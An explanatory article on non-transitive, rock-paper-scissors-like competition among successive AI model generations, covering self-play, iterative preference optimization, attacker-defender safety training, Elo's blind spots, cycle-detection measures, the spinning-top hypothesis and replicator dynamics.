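# Non-transitive competition among successive generations of AI models

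## What it means for model generations to compete non-transitively

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no choice is best. A player who always switches to whatever beats their last choice goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting better at the game. The relation "beats" is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. This doesn't hold in rock-paper-scissors, so the relation there is non-transitive.

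The same pattern can arise among AI models. Developers often train models in rounds, and each round produces a new generation, a model that learns from or against earlier ones. If the second generation beats the first and the third beats the second, the third may still lose to the first. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that training an agent against its latest version assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its predecessor should also beat every earlier agent. Where this assumption fails, each round can improve an agent's play against one opponent but worsen it against another, with no overall gain.

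### One example and the terms it needs

The three generations are G1, G2 and G3. The invented numbers below are the percentages of games that the model in each row wins against the model in each column.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| G2 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| G3 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

This is a payoff matrix, a table of how each strategy fares against every other. A strategy is a complete way of playing, so each model counts as one strategy. Choosing which model to field is then itself a game, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the meta-game in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

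A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The best response to G1 is G2, which wins 70% of the time. Against an opponent who plays G1 half the time and G2 the other half, G2 wins 60%, G3 wins 50% and G1 wins 40%, so G2 is again the best response.

A best response to one opponent can do poorly against most others. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a shared memory. They evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the evolved programs defeated or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved program defeated or tied only 27.9% on average.

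A mixed strategy picks among strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A player who fields G1, G2 and G3 a third of the time each will win exactly 50% of the time against every model in the table. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Always fielding the same model is not an equilibrium here. For example, if both players field G3, either would do better by switching to G1. Balduzzi and colleagues note that in games of this kind the equilibrium mixture loosely takes the place of the "best agent", because there may be no best agent.

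Exploitability measures the distance from that ideal. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and similar work calculate it by averaging, over the players, how much each could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put. This average is never negative and reaches zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If both players field G3, each could gain 20 percentage points, so the exploitability is 20 points; for the equal mixture it is zero. A high score against a fixed set of opponents does not guarantee low exploitability, because an agent can earn that score by exploiting their particular flaws.

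The 20 points are a minimum, however, because G1 is only the best opponent in the table, and one trained specifically against G3 might win more. In large games nobody can compute the true best response, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training an approximate one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze one checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent, and trained a separate opponent for each seat. Freezing the agent makes learning much easier for the opponent because the agent's strategy doesn't change. If the opponent wins, the agent has a real weakness, but a loss could mean either that the agent is sound or that the opponent was trained badly.

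### Three loops in which generations compete

Self-play is training in which a model's opponent is itself, a copy or a jointly trained model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, generated its training games with the best player so far. After each iteration, the new player played against that best player and replaced it if it won more than 55% of the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the successor program, AlphaZero, which dropped this test. In AlphaZero, the latest network always plays both sides. It is then trained on the games to predict the winner better and to choose moves closer to those selected by a deeper search.

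Neither rule compares a new player with anything older than the incumbent. With the win rates above, G2 would pass the threshold against G1, G3 would pass against G2, and a copy of G1 would then pass against G3. These programs evidently did not get stuck in such a cycle in Go or chess, since AlphaZero went on to defeat the strongest existing programs. Self-play suits games where something close to a single scale of skill decides who wins.

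In preference optimization, the competition is between pieces of text. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common version, iterative direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers first train a preference model on existing comparisons of responses so that it can rate new ones. In each round, the current language model writes several responses to every prompt, the preference model selects the best and the worst, and the language model is updated to make the best response more likely relative to the worst. A penalty keeps the updated model close to a reference policy, usually an earlier model. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round.

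One generation "beats" another here when the judge prefers its responses more than half the time. Self-play fine-tuning, the subject of *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), makes this contest explicit by training a language model against its own previous version. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) add in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that developers update the reference policy from time to time, so both the training data and the reference policy may come from recent generations.

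The third loop occurs in safety training. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, and a defender model learns to withstand them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as alternating between training the attacker and training the defender on the resulting prompts. Newer methods train both at once. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender would answer every prompt safely, as scored by the reward model, provided that a plain refusal earns a score of zero. It does not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

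Paulus and colleagues use two separate models and avoid a zero-sum game, because an attacker would win one just by making the defender produce gibberish, without exposing any safety flaw. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

### Reading a cross-generation table

Scores recorded during such training are hard to interpret because a flat score can mean either that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same rate. Simione and Nolfi (2019) make this point in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, where they evolved simulated predator and prey robots against each other. They distinguish between local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents, including ones never met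 in training.

Researchers can distinguish these with a cross-generation table, a payoff matrix whose rows and columns are checkpoints from different points in training, replayed against one another afterwards. In evolutionary robotics, the full table is called a "master tournament", and a "CIAO plot" shows only matches against past opponents.

The tables below, again invented, have four generations of defender in the rows and four of attacker in the columns. Attacker A1 learns to beat defender D1, D2 learns to stop A1, A2 learns to beat D2, and so on. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that the defender stops. In steady escalation, each side builds on what it already had:

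| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| D3 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| D4 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 20 |

The figure is always 20 on the diagonal, where each defender meets the attacker trained to beat it, and always 80 just below the diagonal, where each defender meets the attacker it learned to stop. Training involves only these matches. The progress shows in the other cells. Down each column, later defenders do at least as well as earlier ones, even against attackers trained after them.

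Simione and Nolfi found this pattern in practice, though only with a training method that discarded robots that improved against their training opponents while getting worse against others. Predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. An ordinary method without this filter produced no detectable historical or global progress over the same number of generations.

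They report that earlier experiments of this kind usually produced a limit cycle, in which both sides abandon strategies and later rediscover them. For example, suppose attack X gets past defence P. The defender switches to Q, which stops X, so the attacker switches to Y, which gets past Q. But P stops Y, so the defender goes back to P, and X works again.

| | A1 (X) | A2 (Y) | A3 (X) | A4 (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
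| D1 (P) | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| D2 (Q) | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| D3 (P) | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| D4 (Q) | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The diagonal and the cells just below it are the same as before, so a developer who watched only the latest match could not tell this training run from the escalating one. The runs differ in the repeated rows and in the top right, where old defenders stop later attackers. P, X, Q and Y form a strategy cycle, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, and training is cycling through them.

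Forgetting is the loss of an ability or defence that an earlier generation had. It needs no return to old strategies:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| D3 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| D4 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

D2 stopped 80% of A1's attacks and D4 stops only 20%, but D4 has not reverted to D1, and the old defenders still fail against new attackers. The row averages still rise from 10 to 42.5, so a summary score would hide the loss. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a related problem with counting wins in a master tournament, in which a strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that defeats 498, even if the second beats the first head to head.

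Cycling and forgetting overlap. A training run that goes round a cycle loses old defences, and the forgetting table also contains a closed chain of wins, in which A1 beats D4, D4 beats A3, and so on back to A1. They differ in whether training had to lose the old defences. If one defender could have stopped all four attackers, training failed to preserve what D2 had learned, and practice on old attacks should restore it. In the cyclic case, P and Q are alternatives, and a defender that improves against X gets worse against Y.

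Maintained diversity is a property of a group of models. Suppose that every generation consists of two defenders, facing the attackers from the cyclic example:

| | A1 (X) | A2 (Y) | A3 (X) | A4 (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3, first member | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| D3, second member | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| D4, first member | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| D4, second member | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The later generation still has both of the strategies that previously took turns. Picking a defender at random for each request stops half of all attacks of either kind, while an attacker who knows that only P is in use can succeed 80% of the time. If diversity had collapsed, the two rows for D4 would be identical. Only differences that change results count as diversity here. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors adds nothing to the set.

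### The two conditions for a cycle

For training to go in circles, the payoffs must contain a cycle and the training rule must follow it.

If one rating per model decides every match, generations cannot beat each other in a cycle. When each generation beats its predecessor, ratings rise with every generation, so no later generation can lose to an earlier one. Most real games have both transitive and cyclic structure, and a payoff matrix can be split into a part that ratings explain and a part that they cannot.

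Even when payoffs are cyclic, whether successive generations cycle depends on the training rule. Always training a best response to the latest model produces G1, then G2, then G3, then G1 again. If models are instead trained against an equal mixture of the three, none of the three has an advantage, so training does not favour moving from one to the next.

Chen and colleagues proved two results for an idealised form of preference optimization with one prompt and a fixed list of responses. First, when preferences among three responses form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the model's probabilities oscillate without settling if updates are large enough, rely enough on the model's own outputs and use a reference policy that tracks the current model closely enough. Second, the process converges for any preferences if updates are small enough and the model is tied firmly enough to a fixed reference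 policy. When preferences follow a strongly consistent ranking, aggressive updates cause a different problem, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on the top response.

Kumar and colleagues showed the effect of the training rule by evolving Core War programs in successive rounds and counting every trio in which a defeats b, b defeats c and c defeats a. In the same game, lineages trained against up to ten earlier champions contained 77% fewer such trios than lineages trained against only the latest champion. A count of trios cannot distinguish true cycling from forgetting, and training against old champions should reduce both. Lineages trained against only the latest champion still made progress, with later programs defeating or tying a growing share of human-written programs that they had never faced.

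## Measuring how cyclic a set of models is

Splitting a payoff matrix into its transitive and cyclic parts takes simple arithmetic. The first step is to subtract 50% from every win rate, so that a positive payoff means winning more often than losing. A model's rating is its mean payoff against all the models in the table, including a zero for the match against itself. The difference between two models' ratings is the transitive component of their match, and the rest of the payoff is the cyclic component. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that every symmetric zero-sum game splits in this way. In the cyclic component, each model's payoffs average zero, so its gains against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others.

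In a hypothetical set of three generations (A, B and C), B beats A in 70% of games, C beats B in 70%, and A beats C in 60%. A's payoffs are −0.2 against B and +0.1 against C, so its rating is their sum, −0.1, divided by three, or about −0.033. B's rating is 0 and C's is about +0.033.

| Match | Payoff | Rating difference | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | +0.200 | +0.033 | +0.167 |
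| C against B | +0.200 | +0.033 | +0.167 |
| A against C | +0.100 | −0.067 | +0.167 |

Rating differences cancel out around a loop, so the cyclic component accounts for the entire sum of the three payoffs, which is 0.5. The component is the same on every pair, so it is a third of that sum, or about 0.167, on each.

The ratings rise with each generation and imply that C should beat A in 56.7% of games, but C wins only 40%. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the models were steadily improving, even though the results among them are almost entirely cyclic. Summed over all pairs of models, the squares of the two components add up to the squares of the payoffs, so each component's share of the total can be calculated. The cyclic component's share here is 93%.

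### What Elo and Bradley-Terry scores miss

Most leaderboards use a rating related to this one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player one number, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' numbers. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, estimates these numbers by moving points from the loser to the winner after every game, with more points moved when the result is unexpected. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

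If A, B and C play one another equally often, their Elo ratings settle about 23 points apart with C highest, and Elo predicts that C will beat A 57% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for every match. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) attributed this failure to Elo essentially taking an equal-weight average of the log-odds of winning, which removes the cyclic component. One rating per player can reproduce every win rate only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of three players.

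Ratings from a training run can mislead even more, because generations may play only their neighbours. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever one number per player cannot reproduce the win rates, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings. When the matches form a chain, the ratings add up the log-odds along it. If B beats A 70% of the time, C beats B 70% of the time, and A and C never play, each step is worth 147 points, so C is rated 294 points above A and predicted to beat it 84% of the time. If a training run cycled repeatedly through G1, G2 and G3 from the earlier example, which beat one another in a circle by the same margin, ratings would rise by 147 points per generation. The tenth generation would be rated about 1,325 points above the first, although both are G1.

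The ranking also depends on which opponents are included. Adding a second copy of A to the table lowers C's mean payoff to 0 and raises B's to 0.05, so B takes the lead although no model has changed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows how a cheat can exploit this on leaderboards where users vote between language models, by inserting copies of models that the favoured model beats more convincingly than its rivals do. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), the copies need not be identical as long as they perform alike. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run often perform alike, so a rating over all of them can depend on how often the developer saved one.

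A large cyclic component does not prove that there is a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games that have a clear order but whose margins are not additive. For example, suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. There is no cycle, because X beats both of the others. Yet Y gets the highest rating, here and under Elo, because it beats Z so often. The cyclic component is 0.15 on every pair, nearly as large as for A, B and C.

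This complicates the evidence from real leaderboards. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including about 1.5 million votes on 129 language models from the website Chatbot Arena. The test rejected the model on all eight, but it would also reject a game like that of X, Y and Z. Elo often predicted the next result better than methods that use more numbers per player, which need many games to fit. Even on Chatbot Arena, which had about 23,000 votes per language model, Elo predicted slightly better than a multidimensional rating. One number per player may therefore be enough to predict a typical match. But whether generations form a cycle can depend on a few matches, such as C against A, which have little effect on accuracy averaged over all games.

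### Measures that can detect a cycle

The most direct method is to count cyclic trios, as Kumar and colleagues did with their Core War programs. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) recounts that Kendall and Smith proposed this count as a basic measure of how far results are from a single ranking. The count can be computed from a matrix with 1 where the row model beats the column model and 0 elsewhere. When this matrix is raised to the third power, its diagonal gives the number of three-model cycles through each model. This calculation fails for longer cycles because the diagonal then also counts routes that pass through the same model twice.

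If every pair of models has played and none has tied, checking every trio is enough to reveal whether there are any cycles, however long. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

If coin flips decided every match, a quarter of all trios would be cyclic, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Real counts tend to be far lower. In one election with 16 candidates, *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) found 5 cyclic trios out of 560. The count ignores margins of victory, so a cycle of 51% wins counts the same as one of 90% wins.

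Multidimensional ratings take margins into account. In Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 method, each player has an ordinary rating and a position on a plane. The prediction for a match adds the rating difference to a term that depends on the angle between the two players' positions, measured from the centre. Players spread around the centre like the numbers on a clock face can then beat those up to half a turn ahead of them and lose to those behind.

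They fitted this to eight Go programs. Three of them, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, formed a real cycle. One version of AlphaGo had a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other had a policy network, which proposes moves. The figures are percentages of games won by the program named first.

| Match | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70 | 41 | 72 |
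| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo named the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while the multidimensional version got all three right.

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and describe the whole payoff matrix as a sum of such planes. They prove that each plane is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, depending on whether the players' positions surround the centre, and that at most one plane in the sum is transitive. In a transitive plane, every player has a strength and a consistency, meaning how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The consistency value lets the method rank X above Y, which Elo fails to do.

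*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Nash clustering, which groups models using equilibria instead of ratings. The first cluster contains every model with positive probability in the Nash equilibrium of the table. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. It then removes those models and repeats the process with the rest. Earlier clusters are stronger, and a cluster's size measures how cyclic the models are at that strength.

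The equilibrium mix for A, B and C is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, so all three belong to one cluster. X, Y and Z form three clusters of one, because X beats both Y and Z, and Y beats Z. Adding a second copy of A would split A's 40% between the two copies and change nothing else. A stronger cluster does at least as well as a weaker one when each side mixes its members optimally, though a member of the stronger cluster may still lose to some members of the weaker one.

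### False cycles from too few games

All of these measures start from observed win rates, and chance alone can turn an ordered set of models into an apparent cycle. Imagine three models with a true order, in which the best beats the middle one 55% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 55% of the time and the best beats the worst 60% of the time. The chance that the observed results form a cycle depends on the number of games:

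| Games per pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 21 | about 17% |
| 101 | about 4% |
| 401 | about 0.05% |

*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) uses a starker model, a round robin in which a fixed share of games have random results and the higher-rated player wins the rest. Every cycle in this tournament includes at least one random game. Noise can also distort Nash clustering. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to win rates that came purely from ratings, the clusters grew considerably.

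Evidence for a cycle among three models is convincing only if all three win rates are clearly distinguishable from 50%. With 100 games per pair, the 95% margin of error is about ten points, so an observed win rate of 60% only just qualifies. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 200 games, and detecting 55% takes about 800. A table of 12 models has 66 pairs, which makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. Using a threshold strict enough to account for all 66 raises the requirement for a 60% win rate to about 440 games per pair.

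Arenas for language models often play far fewer games. *Age of LLM* (2026), which pits models against each other in a strategy game, requires at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped, for a stable ranking. With 20 games, the margin of error on a win rate is 22 percentage points. *GENSTRAT* (2026) has more data, with an average of about 430 paired deals for each pair of models that met. The head-to-head result matched the leaderboard order in 41 of those 47 pairs, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Without the significance test, these six might have been mistaken for signs of cycling.

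The table can also fail to show a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from the table. More games between the same agents cannot reveal such a cycle, so researchers have to find new opponents.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

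Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that, in the games people enjoy, strategies of middling strength are the most cyclic. If all the strategies of a game are stacked by strength, and the width at each height shows how cyclic the strategies of that strength are, then under their hypothesis the stack looks like a spinning top, broad in the middle and tapering towards both ends.

The argument is that people keep playing a game only if practice helps them win, so better players must generally beat worse ones. A good game also has different styles that succeed against some opponents and fail against others. As players improve, skill increasingly outweighs style and cycles become rare. At the lowest skill levels, few strategies are bad enough to lose to everyone.

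Cycles can provably be enormous in a wide class of games. The guaranteed length depends on how much information the players can exchange through their moves while each can still either win or lose. If each player can send n bits, then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it, including a single cycle through all of them. The proof constructs these strategies by giving each one a number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up in a fixed table who is supposed to win and play the rest of the game to produce that result.

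A Go board has 361 points. Suppose the players leave the centre empty and each fills their own half of the rest, 180 points. The order in which a player places their stones identifies their strategy, and there are 180! possible orders (180 × 179 × ... × 1), which is more than 2^1000. After 360 moves the board always looks the same. Black then resigns if the table has Black losing, and otherwise plays the centre point and goes on to win. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. For tic-tac-toe, the same method guarantees any pattern of wins and losses among only 47 strategies.

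Players trying to win would not play Go like this, so the theorem does not show whether programs in training will meet such cycles. It also does not show that cycles become rare among the strongest players. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine games. Eight were board games: Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Quoridor in two sizes, 3×3 Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a reversed tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. For each, they created up to 2,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, some of which tried to lose. A fixed seed makes a player's moves repeatable, so two games per pair, one from each side, gave the exact result. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used the results of 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest at middling strength.

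The AlphaStar result is the weakest of these. Its agents learned to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents lose to nearly all the others, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training and not StarCraft itself. In their supplement, they also generated random games by giving every strategy a random strength and adding a random bonus to each match. These games had the spinning-top shape too, because most strategies had middling strength and cycles form more easily where many strategies are similar in strength. Some of the bulge in real games could likewise come from which strategies the researchers sampled.

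### How many opponents prevent cycling

The hypothesis matters for training because the width of the top affects how many opponents a new generation must face. Czarnecki and colleagues analysed an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. Training keeps a fixed-size population and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every current member.

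They proved that this process converges if the population is at least as large as the strongest layer it has reached, provided this layer lies above the widest one. A population that starts entirely below the widest layer must be as large as that layer.

A layer made up of rock, paper and scissors shows why. With a population of one, training cycles through the three strategies endlessly. A population of three can hold the whole layer, and once it does, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. Higher layers are narrower, so three members are enough for them too.

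Real games do not have such clean layers. A weaker result holds for Nash clusters. If the population contains a whole cluster, a strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training on their payoff tables, starting with the weakest strategies and always choosing as a replacement the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game of skill, but above a critical size, almost all runs reached the best strategies. No population size helped in a purely cyclic game, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one.

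Developers cannot determine the required number, because measuring the widest layer would mean exploring the whole game. They can lower the number by starting at a higher level of skill, for example by first training a model to imitate skilled human players.

### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They used more than a billion games from two websites, sampling 120,000 per month from Lichess, the larger of the two. They treated each band of Elo ratings as one strategy and filled the payoff matrix with the average results between bands. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-band cycles peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700. In simulated training on these payoffs, populations of 50 or more converged.

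The method makes the shape hard to interpret. Each band averages over many players, which hides most differences in individual style. A cycle requires a lower band to beat a higher one on average, and chance can easily produce that between neighbouring bands that are nearly even. Where two bands had no recorded games, the researchers filled in the result that Elo predicts, and these predictions alone cannot form a cycle. Such gaps are probably most common at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so filling them this way may explain part of the narrowing.

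Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which players rated above 2400 met opponents rated above 2200. When they kept only pairs with more than 80 games, their decomposition found chess to be fully transitive. StarCraft tournament results looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result is consistent with cycles being rare among the strongest players, but a sample of strong players cannot show whether cycles are more common at middle skill levels.

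### Outside games that reward skill

The argument for the spinning top relies on selection, since people keep playing games in which practice helps and drop the rest. Nobody selected preference judgements or attacks on safety-trained models this way. Czarnecki and colleagues also found games without this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several fields, and whoever sends more to a field wins it. The Nash clusters in this game kept growing with strength, because a player who always favours the same fields is easy to beat, so strong players must randomise over every arrangement of their troops. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, showed a similar pattern. A defender that must spread limited capacity over many kinds of attack may be more like a Blotto player than a chess player. If so, cycles could become more common as both sides improve.

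Some evidence suggests that language models form a hierarchy. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), models debated the answers to exam questions, and 55 pairings produced one marginal violation of transitivity. But these models differed widely in ability and had not learned by competing with one another, so the result is weak evidence about successive generations that learn that way.

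*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that if payoffs change smoothly with the competitors' traits, similar competitors approach a perfect hierarchy in expectation. This is a reason to expect few cycles even in a game that nobody designed. Over a small enough range of traits, a smooth payoff is almost linear in the difference between two competitors, so it is close to a difference in ratings. Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ little, so a short stretch of training should look transitive even in a game with cycles. The cycles are more likely to appear between distant generations, or near an equilibrium, where no small change brings an advantage and the linear part vanishes.

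## Cyclic dominance in evolving populations

A payoff matrix shows which strategies beat which, but not how common each becomes as the winners multiply. Strategies that beat each other in a cycle could take turns being the most common indefinitely, settle into a stable mix, or die out until only one remains. Evolutionary game theory, which was first developed to explain animal behaviour, gives the conditions for each outcome.

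In the basic models of evolutionary game theory, each individual has one strategy for life, which it does not choose. It meets other members of the population at random, and the better it does, the more copies it leaves, either as offspring or as imitators. The population resembles a player with a mixed strategy, and the mix changes as some strategies spread and others decline.

### The replicator equation

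Suppose that nᵢ individuals use strategy i. Their payoff fᵢ is what the strategy earns on average against a random member of the population. Each of them makes copies at the rate c + fᵢ, where c is a background rate that is the same for everyone. The whole population therefore grows at the rate c + f̄, where f̄ is the average payoff over all members. The growth rate of a strategy's share, xᵢ, is the strategy's own growth rate minus the population's, so c cancels out:

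dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average and to the share itself, since more individuals make more copies. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003), Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978. It assumes an infinitely large population and cannot introduce new strategies, because a share of zero stays at zero.

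In rock-paper-scissors, let x, y and z be the shares of the population playing rock, paper and scissors. A win scores a, a loss scores −b and a tie scores 0. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average score is az − by. Paper's average score is ax − bz, and scissors' is ay − bx.

For example, suppose a and b are both 1 and the population is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The average payoff is zero, so paper spreads at a rate of 30% per unit of time, while rock shrinks at 10% and scissors at 20%. As paper becomes common and rock becomes rare, scissors starts to do better than average and spreads.

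### Spiralling in, going round or spiralling out

The shares always rise and fall in this order. Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on a and b. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) shows this by tracking the product of the three shares, P = xyz. P is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and is zero when any strategy is missing.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, which here is the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff. In the sum of the payoffs, each share appears once with a and once with −b, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum is a − b. The average payoff is (a − b)(xy + yz + zx). Putting these together gives

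(dP/dt)/P = (a − b)[1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)] = ½(a − b)[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²]

The squares are never negative, and they are all zero only when the shares are equal. Otherwise, the sign of a − b determines whether P rises, falls or stays constant.

If a is greater than b, the product keeps rising and the population spirals inward until each strategy has a third. If a equals b, the product never changes and the population follows a closed orbit, returning repeatedly to its starting shares. Its swings are small if it starts near equal shares and large if it starts near an edge. If a is less than b, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals outward, towards states in which at least one strategy has almost vanished.

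The spirals can be fast. A small departure from equal shares shrinks by about 70% with each turn when a = 2 and b = 1, and more than triples with each turn when a = 1 and b = 2.

Individuals with the same strategy tie, so those with a common strategy mostly earn zero, while those with a rare one mostly win or lose. When wins outweigh losses, rare strategies earn more on average, which protects strategies that are dying out. Common strategies have the advantage when losses outweigh wins.

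For three wins and three losses that all differ in size, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the population settles at a stable mix if the product of the wins is greater than the product of the losses, follows closed orbits if the products are equal, and spirals outward otherwise. The three shares in the mix need not be equal.

Win rates always give closed orbits, because one model's gain is exactly its opponent's loss, which makes the two products equal. For G1, G2 and G3 in the first section, both a and b are 0.2. Any small addition to the payoffs or to the rule of change can turn a closed orbit into an inward or outward spiral. In *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008), Claussen and Traulsen call this exact balance of gains and losses a special case that theorists often assume but that need not hold in nature.

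### One near-monopoly after another

Near the edge of the outward spiral, the population consists almost entirely of rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each near-monopoly lasts longer than the one before, but none is permanent.

While rock dominates, paper earns about a per encounter and scissors about −b, so paper grows from a tiny share at the rate a and scissors shrinks at the rate b. Once paper has taken over, scissors can invade, but it first has to grow back at the rate a, which takes b/a times as long as its decline did. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, proves that each period of dominance is longer than the previous one by a factor that approaches b/a.

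With a = 0.5 and b = 1, each period of dominance lasts twice as long as the one before. If rock dominates for 10 units of time, scissors falls to about one in 22,000. Paper then dominates for 20 units, and rock falls to about one in 485 million. Scissors then dominates for 40 units, and paper falls to about one in 200 quadrillion.

An observer could easily mistake this for progress that has finished, because nothing seems to change for long periods before the leading strategy collapses. Gaunersdorfer shows that each strategy's average share over time never settles on the outward spiral, whereas on closed orbits and inward spirals it approaches the equilibrium share. If each near-monopoly lasts twice as long as the one before, the strategy whose near-monopoly is just ending has led for about 57% of the time so far, its predecessor for 29% and the other strategy for 14%. The strategies rotate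 through these shares as each near-monopoly ends.

Robert May and Warren Leonard found this behaviour in 1975 in a model of three competing species. Their model tracks population sizes instead of shares. Each species limits its own growth with strength 1 and the growth of the other two with strengths α and β. Barendregt and Thomas (*Heteroclinic Cycling and Extinction in May-Leonard Models with Demographic Stochasticity*, 2021) explain that the ever longer cycles appear when α and β add up to more than 2 and one of them is below 1. In their example, where these two strengths are 0.8 and 1.3, an invader grows at a rate of 0.2 and a loser declines at 0.3, so each near-monopoly lasts about 1.5 times as long as the last.

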